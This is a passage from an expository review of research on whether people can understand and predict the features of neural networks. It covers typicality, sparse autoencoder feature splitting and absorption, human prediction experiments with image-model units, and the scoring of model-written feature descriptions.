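The studies also measured different things. In the image studies, people judged how typical a particular photograph was of its category. An awkward angle or a strange background could make it less typical, and those differences are present in the classifier's input. In the language studies, people judged how typical a kind of thing was of its category, and the models received only its name. The word "penguin" doesn't show that penguins can't fly, so a model has to draw on what it has learned, and it may not do so when the sentence is just "This is a penguin".

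The measures also differ. A classifier's score for *bird* indicates whether something is a bird, and training has made that score as accurate as possible. Language models are not trained to produce a particular cosine between "robin" and "bird", and this cosine may also reflect how common the words are or how they are used in a sentence. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, summarise earlier studies as generally finding typicality effects in language models, and stronger ones in models that combine images and text. A model could therefore contain the relevant knowledge in a form that the cosine does not measure.

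The choice of measure and task seems the most likely explanation, although the existing studies can't separate its effect from that of images. A cleaner test would present the same 30 birds as pictures and as words to one model that accepts both, and apply the same measure each time.

### Similar overall, but opaque in detail

Even perfect agreement with people on similarity would not show that a model's features are understandable. Suppose a tiny network has two units, one active on dogs and the other on cars. A photograph of a dog gives the internal state (1, 0) and a photograph of a car gives (0, 1). If we rotate all the states by 45 degrees, they become:

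$$\text{dog: } (0.71,\ 0.71) \qquad \text{car: } (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Rotation doesn't change angles, so the cosine between any two photographs is the same before and after. For dog and car, it is 0 both times. Every comparison based on similarity would therefore give the same result for both versions. But after the rotation, the second unit responds equally to dogs and cars, much like the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

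Conversely, each feature active on *robin* might be easy to understand even if the whole set gives a ranking of birds that no person would recognise. So the near-zero correlations that Bolik and colleagues found suggest caution about assuming that what is typical for people is also typical for the model, but they are not evidence that people would fail to understand the individual features.

### The level at which models name things

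Sawyer and colleagues tested whether models tend to name things at the basic level. They used Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, which both take a picture and a written instruction and reply in words. They asked each model to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs "in minimal words", with 50 photographs from each of 565 categories that they treated as basic. They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name.

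| | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 60% | 52% |
| Living things | 63% | 54% |
| Other things | 59% | 51% |
| All photographs, when told to answer as an expert | 54% | 49% |

*Share of answers that contained the basic-level name, calculated from the counts in Sawyer and colleagues.*

Sawyer and colleagues counted a rate of at least 50% as a human-like preference, and both models met this threshold. The threshold is rather arbitrary, because they had no answers from people for the same photographs. The method also doesn't distinguish between answers that lack the expected word because they are more specific, more general, synonymous or wrong, and it would count "a golden retriever dog" as basic because it contains "dog". The makers of the photograph collection chose its categories partly by how often people use their names, so a model that merely favours common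 words would do well.

The wording of the instruction also affects which level the models use. When they were free to write more, they produced descriptions such as "Air Canada passenger plane" and did not clearly use one level more often than the others.

The drop in the last row resembles what Tanaka and Taylor found in human experts, who use more specific names in their own field. But the expert instruction also made the model generate a statement of its supposed profession before describing the picture. The limit stayed at 30 tokens, so some answers may have been cut off before they named the object.

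Whatever the right percentage is, it describes the words a model produces. A model that outputs "dog" may have a single feature for dogs, or a separate feature for every breed, each of which makes that word more likely. These two sets of features would look very different to people examining them. To find out how specific the features are, researchers have to look at what activates them.

### Placing features in a taxonomy

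Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of its 40 layers. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the lowest branches of a tree, in which *Pembroke corgi* comes under *corgi*, and *corgi* under *dog*. For each feature, the researchers listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest category in the tree that contains them all. They then calculated the feature's coverage:

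$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes that activate the feature}}{\text{number of classes in the smallest category containing them}}$$

At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven kinds of bird, with 12% coverage. By layer 36, there were 90 features that responded to more than one class and had 100% coverage. They matched categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

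These 90 features are less than 1% of the autoencoder's total, and some of the categories are small. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a feature that responds to both has full coverage. But the measure also gives low scores to features with a single exception. If a feature responds to every breed of dog and also to teddy bears, the smallest category containing both is huge, so the feature covers very little of it. A person might still understand the feature quite well as "dogs, and teddy bears".

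Some of the matching categories are also not at the basic level. People who see a flute usually call it a flute, not a woodwind instrument. A feature can fit a taxonomy exactly but be at a level that people seldom use for naming.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a taxonomy of living things. The researchers trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of many species. This kind of autoencoder has to reconstruct the model's internal state as well as it can from the first few features alone, then from those plus a second group, and so on. The early features should therefore be broad and the later ones narrow. The five nested levels had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data.

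For each feature, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most and calculated the depth of each pair's closest common ancestor in the taxonomy, where 2 means the same phylum, 3 the same class and 4 the same order. The averages for the five levels were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later features were generally more specific, but the first three were much narrower than kingdoms.

Using only the top images probably makes features look narrower than they are. For example, the top images for a feature that responds to all dogs might show only golden retrievers. Olson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting all the classes that activate a feature.

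### Feature splitting and absorption

A feature's level can also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger autoencoder replace a broad feature in a smaller one. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but does not activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature activates on those cases instead.

Both follow from the pressure to use few features. Suppose a model represents a golden retriever by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for *dog* and one for *golden retriever*. An autoencoder with these two features needs an activation of 1 for each, a total of 2. If its retriever feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the state perfectly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so the second solution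 is better, and it leaves the dog feature active on all dogs except golden retrievers.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain splitting in a similar way. They imagine a model that has one direction for pets in general, one for dogs and one for cats. What an autoencoder learns depends on how many features it can spare for this family:

- With one feature, it learns a mixture that is active on all pets.
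- With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active on all pets.
- With three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately.

The theory predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the autoencoder is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. In one case, they followed the feature for inputs that begin with the letter "a".

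| Features in the autoencoder | Active on "ab…" | Active on "ah…" | Active on "ap…" | Active on "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

*Share of inputs with each beginning that activate the most general "a" feature, from Peng and colleagues.*

In the middle-sized autoencoder, three narrower features replaced the general one on most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Describing the remaining general feature as "begins with a" would be accurate for "ah" but wrong for three-quarters of the inputs beginning with "ab". The largest autoencoder again has the general feature, alongside the narrow ones.

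The number of active features allowed per input also matters. The smaller autoencoders were allowed fewer, and when Peng and colleagues raised their limit to match the largest one's, the general feature no longer disappeared. Most features also do not split, since about 70% of the feature directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. These results come from models built to represent whole texts, and Peng and colleagues leave tests of the theory on the internal states of models that generate text to future work.

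The largest autoencoder for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs of a broad feature and a narrower one within it. Some pairs form chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. These chains would be well suited to testing whether people understand features of medium generality best, because the features come from the same model and differ mainly in how general they are.

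Splitting and absorption should make features hard to understand for different reasons. A feature that has split off from a broader one may be too narrow to name easily, but the category it covers can still be simple. For example, a feature for golden retrievers is no more complicated than one for dogs. Absorption makes the category itself more complicated. "Dog" has a Boolean complexity of 1, "dog and not golden retriever" has a complexity of 2, and each further excluded breed adds another term. A page of top-activating examples also doesn't show these exceptions.

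Absorption may reverse the usual effect of typicality. Peng and colleagues theorize that autoencoders learn the most common features first. If so, common kinds of dog, which people may well consider typical, are the most likely to have their own features. A general dog feature might then be active on a rare breed but inactive on a golden retriever, and people predicting when it is active would be wrong about the cases they were most confident about.

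Features can also have exceptions for other reasons. In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and added up to five adjectives to each, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active, but typically between 20% and 60% of them became inactive, and the share grew as the phrase got longer. Bolik and colleagues doubt that the main cause is absorption, in which a feature for yellow shovels would take over. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost features in much the same way as the others.

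Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers, and most of these were now just below the activation threshold. A small change in the internal state could have turned them off. An ordinary adjective can therefore stop a feature from activating on a clear member of its category. A prediction task should include some very typical cases that don't activate the feature, as well as near misses.

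## Experiments in which people predict visual features

Since 2020, several research groups have shown people images that activate a unit or feature of an image model, then asked them to predict how it would respond to a new image. The early experiments tested mostly extreme cases. A 2026 study found that people could predict some of those cases correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, and used two other tasks instead.

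### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on units in Inception V1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. On one side of a screen, participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly, and on the other side, nine that activated it least. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants chose the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, then found out whether they were right. Random guesses would be right half the time.

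The reference images on either side were photographs in one version of the task and synthetic images in another. A program makes a synthetic image by starting with random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise or lower the unit's activation. Synthetic images were supposed to be more precise than photographs because they should contain only what activates the unit. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky matter.

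In practice, photographs worked better than synthetic images. Ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and they were close to chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

Reference photographs may have an advantage because the test images are photographs too. Under the exemplar model, a match in background or general look would help people, as would a match in whatever activates the unit. Simple matching of this kind seems to partly explain how people choose. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found that a program that picks the test image most similar to any reference image agrees moderately well with people's choices, at least for units in early layers.

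A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the example photographs participants saw. They were right 73% of the time when shown one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when shown nine from each end of the activation range. More examples and low-end examples both tended to help, as expected from laboratory experiments in which people learn a category from members and non-members.

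People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. This doesn't contradict the prediction that experts should understand narrow features better, because that prediction is about knowledge of the subject matter, such as dog breeds.

Borowski and colleagues also looked at which units people found easy. These seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the difficult ones had varied examples or matched no human concept. This fits the prediction about parts, but the researchers formed this impression only after seeing the scores. They were also often surprised that participants had picked the right image.

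People do worse when they have to say which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) had people predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as a guide and 60% with no guide. Other simple ways of showing what activates the unit helped about as much.

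### Larger models and less extreme images

The 2020 experiments used one small network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the same task online with nine models and 84 randomly chosen units from each. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Most had learned from about a million photographs, and two from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the researchers' quality checks.

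Units were no easier to predict in models with more parameters or in models trained on more data. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception V1, which was almost a decade old. People again predicted more accurately with photographs than with synthetic images in every model tested with both. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

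An average could also stay stable because opposite trends cancel out. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found that as models grow, neurons with close matches in other models become more selective, while the rest become less selective. It used an AI model as the judge instead of people.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the models. In the standard version, the strongly activating test photograph came from the unit's top 200 in a collection of about 1.3 million. In the harder versions, it came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, while the reference images stayed the same. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell steeply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units that were easiest to predict in the standard version were not reliably easy in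 the harder versions.

This is the clearest evidence so far for the prediction that a test using only typical cases will overstate how well people understand a feature. But the harder test may have been partly unfair. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, an image at the 99th percentile ranks about 13,000th, and the collection has only about 1,300 photographs of each category. If a unit responded only to golden retrievers, all the photographs of them would rank well above that point. Neither test photograph would show a golden retriever, so even a person who understood the unit perfectly would have to guess.

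Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection, that the top images might reflect a separate kind of behaviour. They plotted the activations of 15 units from Inception V1, which tapered off smoothly with no separate cluster at the top. The units therefore seem to be graded, like most everyday categories. It is unclear how many of the errors involved peripheral members and how many involved images that hardly activate the unit.

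The images that most strongly activate a unit can reveal little about the other images that activate it, as with one unit in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that 59 of the 60 photographs that most strongly activate the unit show monarch butterflies. But 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs don't activate it at all. Even at the activation threshold that best separates monarchs from other subjects, over 99% of the photographs above the threshold show something other than monarchs, partly because monarchs are so rare in the collection. A viewer who saw the top images would describe the unit as "monarch butterflies" and do very well on a test with extreme images, but that description would be wrong for most of the photographs that activate the unit.

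Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could name what units respond to. For each of 2,304 units in two hidden layers, five or six people looked at 100 synthetic images and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the people said yes for only 4.3% of the units in one layer and 3.1% in the other. These figures are low partly because people had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Still, the contrast with the high scores in the other experiments suggests that people can often pick the right image without being able to name an object the unit responds to.

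### How much people can do by elimination

Another way to pick the right image without knowing what a unit responds to is to rule out the photograph that resembles the least activating images. If those images include corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the answer is probably the other photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do with this strategy. For two of the classifiers from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, they kept each unit's least activating photographs but replaced its nine most activating ones with photographs from the middle of its activation range, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it.

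If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. People scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people). Both results are reliably above chance and differ from each other, so the same accuracy on the task does not indicate the same level of understanding for both models.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 was slightly ahead of ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. The order reversed when Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, which left ViT-B/32 with a gain of about 26 points and ResNet-50 with 23.

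The reversal depends on the method of correction, however. Suppose a person knows what the unit responds to in a fraction $k$ of the trials and otherwise relies on elimination, which works with probability $b$. The person's accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)b$, which gives:

$$k = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}, \qquad k_{\text{ResNet-50}} = \frac{0.83 - 0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.58, \qquad k_{\text{ViT-B/32}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{0.464} \approx 0.57$$

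With this correction, the two models are nearly tied. The control shows that small differences in raw accuracy aren't enough to rank models, but it is weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. It also shows that elimination explains less than half of people's accuracy above chance.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two new tasks. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because testing single neurons can be misleading. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons are harder to interpret than the main directions along which its internal states vary. In an earlier experiment, described in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found that testing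 neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

For the new study, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the final internal states of each of six models. They chose 559 photographs of different kinds of things. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per model, or almost 6,000 in total.

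Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature and nine photographs that strongly activate it. Each photograph came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the feature is active. In the first task, they saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click depends on the new photograph's own heatmap, which participants didn't see. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share with lower values than the heatmap's average. In simplified form, the score is:

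$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest point scores 1, a click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the coldest point scores 0. Suppose the golden retriever feature is active on a small part of a photograph, so that 80% of the heatmap is below average. A click on a point hotter than 90% of the heatmap scores 0.75. If the feature were more spread out, with only half of the heatmap below average, the same click would score 0.9.

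Random clicks don't always average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level. They average 0.5 for the spread-out feature in the example but only 0.35 for the concentrated one. Concentrated features therefore get lower scores, at least when people click at random.

The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measured plausibility with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, by how well a description fits the most active part of each of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions score 0.19 on average. They measured agreement by using a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither score measures whether a description is too broad or too narrow, since people may all agree on a plausible description that covers more than the feature does.

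### Results for six models

About 440 people took part, and the researchers analysed roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks. Two of the six models were supervised, meaning they were trained to sort photographs into named categories. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use without such labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

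| Model | Clicks | Clicks, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80 | 69 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86 | 74 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 72 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 80 | 72 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71 | 58 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

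*Scores from Colin and colleagues, with click scores multiplied by 100. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.*

The fairest comparison is between the standard supervised model and the four foundation models, because they are about the same size. The supervised model did better than all four on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The three measures also ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84, even though people pointed in one task and wrote in the other.

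The size of the supervised model's lead is less certain. To check the click scores, the researchers made new heatmaps with a different method and rescored the same clicks. The supervised model still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6 points to 1. Its leads over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large, at 9 and 16 points. DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the small supervised model.

Plausibility also depends on the scoring model. The researchers tried six alternatives to CLIP for scoring. Among the models of standard size, the supervised one always ranked first and SigLIP last, but the order in between varied. With one alternative, CLIP's own features fell from first to third among the four foundation models.

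People's confidence predicted these results poorly. It was highest for DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Average confidence for each model fell between 3.38 and 3.68, so people seem to have felt about equally sure with all six.

In the 2023 study, confidence was a better guide to accuracy. When people had photographs as reference images, their more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model. The two findings are compatible because a person may sense which of their own answers are likely to be wrong without noticing that one model's features are harder than another's. People may also feel sure of a wrong description if the top examples all look alike.

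### Concentrated activation and coarse similarity

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the ranking, and found two. The first is how concentrated a feature's activation is within an image. They measured it from the heatmaps with this formula:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and $x_i$ is the heat at each one. For a picture with four pixels, $H$ is 1 when all the heat is on one pixel, about 0.59 when it is split equally between two, and 0 when it is split equally among all four. Across the six models, average concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

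This fits the prediction that people should understand features for identifiable parts more easily. A feature for a part such as a beak or a wheel covers a small area, whereas one spread over half the picture could be responding to the object, its surroundings or the combination. But the measure doesn't distinguish a beak from a small patch of texture, so a proper test would have to compare part features with equally concentrated texture features.

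The second property is agreement with people about coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement with one set of these judgments had a correlation of about 0.85 with all three measures. The correlations for a second set were weaker, at 0.6 to 0.7, and could be due to chance. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, was not clearly related to any of the measures.

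Research on the basic level offers a plausible explanation. If a model separates categories like *dog* and *chair* much as people do, its features may be more likely to follow boundaries that people already know. The study does not show that features of medium generality are the easiest, however, because it compared whole models and did not sort features by how general they are.

The rotated network in the previous section showed that a model can match people's similarity judgments without having understandable neurons. This is less of a problem for an autoencoder's features, because an autoencoder can find the separate directions for dogs and cars even after a rotation. Agreement about similarity may therefore be more relevant to these features than to neurons.

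The finding about concentration seems to conflict with the 2023 study. Zimmermann and colleagues also suspected that concentrated activation would make units easier to predict, but they found no reliable relationship when they compared units within each model, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. One likely reason is that their participants saw whole photographs without heatmaps, so they couldn't see where a unit was active, and concentration made little difference. In the 2026 study, a small bright area on the heatmap showed people exactly where to look.

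If this is right, concentration may matter more because of how researchers present features than because of how people form categories. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same features with and without heatmaps.

### Other explanations for the ranking

The study compares only six models, so it is hard to tell which of their many differences matters. It reports 33 correlations, each between a property of the models and one of the three measures. Seven are statistically significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. Only the correlation between concentration and plausibility remains significant after the standard correction for running 33 tests. The correlations are also not independent, because the three measures rank the models similarly and concentrated models may also be the ones that match people's judgments of coarse similarity.

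Each model has hundreds of features, so researchers could use the data for a stronger test by checking whether the more concentrated features within a model are easier to locate and describe. This would keep most differences between models from affecting the comparison.

The small number of models also weakens a conclusion in the paper's title, that a model's capability is unrelated to its interpretability. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations between interpretability and performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was significant, but a fairly strong trade-off remains possible.

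The supervised models may have led because of their training. They had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, all of which have human names. The researchers used photographs from the same collection, chose the features that mattered most for the same classification, and took the supervised models' states from just before the final answer, which would be expected to follow those categories closely. Foundation models learn to represent much more than these categories, so some of their features may be useful for other purposes and look strange in this test.

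Colin and colleagues instead suggest that general-purpose training itself leads to features that work well but make little sense to people, since foundation models fell behind whether they learned from captions or from images alone. The results for CLIP and SigLIP do show that learning from human language isn't enough to match the supervised model. But captions describe whole scenes in many different ways, which is very different from giving every photograph one of 1,000 names.

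Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train a foundation model further on ImageNet's categories and see whether its features become easier to understand. They could also repeat the study with photographs of things that aren't in ImageNet. If the supervised models' lead comes from the category names, they should lose much of it on these photographs.

The click task may also have a shortcut. A person who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object would often be right, because features that matter for classifying a photograph are probably often active on its main object. If supervised models have more such features, they would score higher without people understanding them any better. Researchers could test for this with the same control that exposed elimination, by showing people uninformative examples and measuring how well they click.

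### What small studies can show

Two other recent studies asked people about visual features on a smaller scale. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, three people compared the top images of two neurons and picked the set that seemed more focused on one thing. Both studies measured whether people notice a pattern, which is much easier than predicting a feature's response.

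In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked 21 people to predict where two features would activate in photographs. The features came from an autoencoder trained on photographs of birds. One responds to branches and the other to water. For each feature, participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked as low, medium or high activation. They wrote down what they thought the feature responds to, then predicted the level for each square in ten new photographs. Five of the new photographs strongly activated the feature, and five were random.

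In this small experiment, most people correctly identified the features as branches and water, but found it much harder to predict where they were active. The average correlation between people's marks and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. In six of the 20 test photographs, the feature was inactive everywhere, and only 7 of the 16 people in the analysis marked all or almost all of these correctly. Those seven had also written more detailed descriptions of the feature than the others.

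The scores may even be too high, because the researchers left out five people whose descriptions were missing or very vague. Leaving them out makes sense for checking whether a description helps, but they may have understood the features least.

The study's main purpose was to test whether a language model could stand in for people. The model did the same task from written captions of the squares and scored higher than the average person on both features. Across 14 test photographs, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. Both people and the model did better on water than on branches, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two features.

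Sixteen people are enough to show that someone can name a feature but predict it poorly. Estimating how often this happens requires testing many features. In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues checked how well smaller samples reproduced the overall score. Samples of ten neurons were typically off by about 0.03, and samples of 30 by about 0.014. Extrapolating from these figures, a sample of two would typically be off by about 0.07, more than the original gap of 0.06 in click scores between the supervised model and CLIP.

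## Tests of written feature descriptions, by people and by models

A large sparse autoencoder can have a million features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually have one language model (the explainer) write the descriptions and another (the judge) score them. This lets them test thousands of features, but a high score shows only that a model could use the description. A few studies have also had people use the descriptions or do the judge's task.

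### How models write and score descriptions

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example for one feature of the language model Gemma 2. The explainer received 15 passages that strongly activate the feature, with the activating words marked. The passages mentioned, among other things, a round bowl, circular craters on the Moon and an itchy, round mosquito bite. Asked to sum up in one sentence what activates the feature, the explainer answered "words describing round or circular shapes" and added a few examples of such words.

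The judge then received this description and 15 new passages, and had to list the ones on which it expected the feature to be active. Five of them describe something round or circular, such as a crater or a flying disc. Another is a near miss that mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports competition. The other nine have nothing to do with shapes. Suppose the feature is active on exactly those five, and the judge lists four of them and the near miss:

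| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts "active" | 4 (hits) | 1 (false alarm) |
| Judge predicts "inactive" | 1 (miss) | 9 (correct rejections) |

The simplest score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, is the share of predictions that are right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{hits} + \text{correct rejections}}{\text{all passages}} = \frac{4 + 9}{15} \approx 0.87$$

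But a judge that always answered "inactive" would still score 10/15, or 0.67. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones. The judge in the example gets ½(4/5 + 9/10) = 0.85, and the one that always answers "inactive" gets 0.5.

Neither score gives near misses any extra weight. A judge whose only mistake was the "eleventh round" would score 0.93 on the first and 0.95 on the second. A description that is too broad can therefore score well if few test passages are near misses.

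Researchers call this task "detection". In a variant called "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some words marked and says whether the marked words fit the description. In "simulation", the judge predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

### An early check of automatic labels

Automatic labels are older than these methods. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a program to label units in image classifiers. It chose from about 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours to whole scenes, that people had already marked in a large set of photographs. For each unit, the program found the regions where activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept:

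$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

The unit got the label of the best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042.

People checked each label by looking at the 15 image patches that most activated a unit in AlexNet and saying whether the phrase described most of them. The researchers counted only units that already had a human-written label people had accepted. For these units, people accepted the program's label 71% of the time in the last of five layers but only 37% in the first. A second group judged the human-written labels and accepted 91% in the last layer and 76% to 83% in the others.

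Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily about objects and parts, which are more common in the last layer, than about the shapes and textures of earlier layers. This weakly supports the prediction that people find features for identifiable parts easier to understand. The support is weak because the comparison is between whole layers and counts objects together with parts, and because a person only has to recognise a pattern to accept a phrase for a unit's top patches.

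### People who use a description

Writing new text that activates a feature is harder than approving a label. *Semantic Regexes* asked 24 AI experts to do this for 12 features of the language model GPT-2. For each description they saw, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the resulting 568 phrases through the model and scored each person by subtracting the near miss's activation from the highest activation among the three phrases.

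Half of the descriptions were in ordinary English, and half were short formulas called semantic regexes. For example, one formula stands for any time of day followed by the exact text "p.m." For 9 of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the formulas as with ordinary English.

The mistakes are more informative than this count. One feature responds to variants of the phrase "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase expresses anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore wrote a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means as a near miss. The sentence expresses no anticipation or prediction, but it activated the feature strongly. Another participant took a description of times in the "p.m." format to mean any time in the evening, and left out "p.m." The formula for days of the week also caused mistakes, leading many people to write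 a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

In the first two cases, the participants relied on what the words mean, but the feature depended on the words themselves. According to the theory view, a category should be easier to learn when a reason connects its members. These examples suggest that such a reason can also make predictions worse if it doesn't fit the feature.

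The study can't show how often people understand features, because the researchers chose features that already had accurate descriptions of both kinds. It does suggest that the descriptions that work best for a judge may differ from the ones that work best for people. On a much larger set of GPT-2 features, the judge's average balanced accuracy at detection was 0.86 with the best English descriptions and 0.81 with the formulas.

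In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained an autoencoder with 3,072 features on a system for searching medical literature. Five medical experts read model-written descriptions of 30 features and rated how likely each feature was to be active on a given passage, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of the 30 passages, 15 activated the feature being rated. The experts' average ratings were right for 27 passages, with three misses and no false alarms.

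This is the most direct evidence so far that people can use written descriptions to make predictions, but it comes from a favourable sample. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, about 2% of the autoencoder's features. They counted a passage as active only if the feature was among the 20 most active on it, which leaves out many peripheral cases. The average of five ratings is also probably more accurate than one expert's rating. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy for features like these could be between about 74% and 97%.

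In another example from the same study, medical knowledge could mislead an expert. A passage on treating children with retinoids, a class of drugs, recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months. The feature described as "laboratory" is inactive on it, apparently because the passage never uses that word. A doctor, who knows that laboratories run these tests, would probably expect the feature to be active.

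### Similar texts that don't activate the feature

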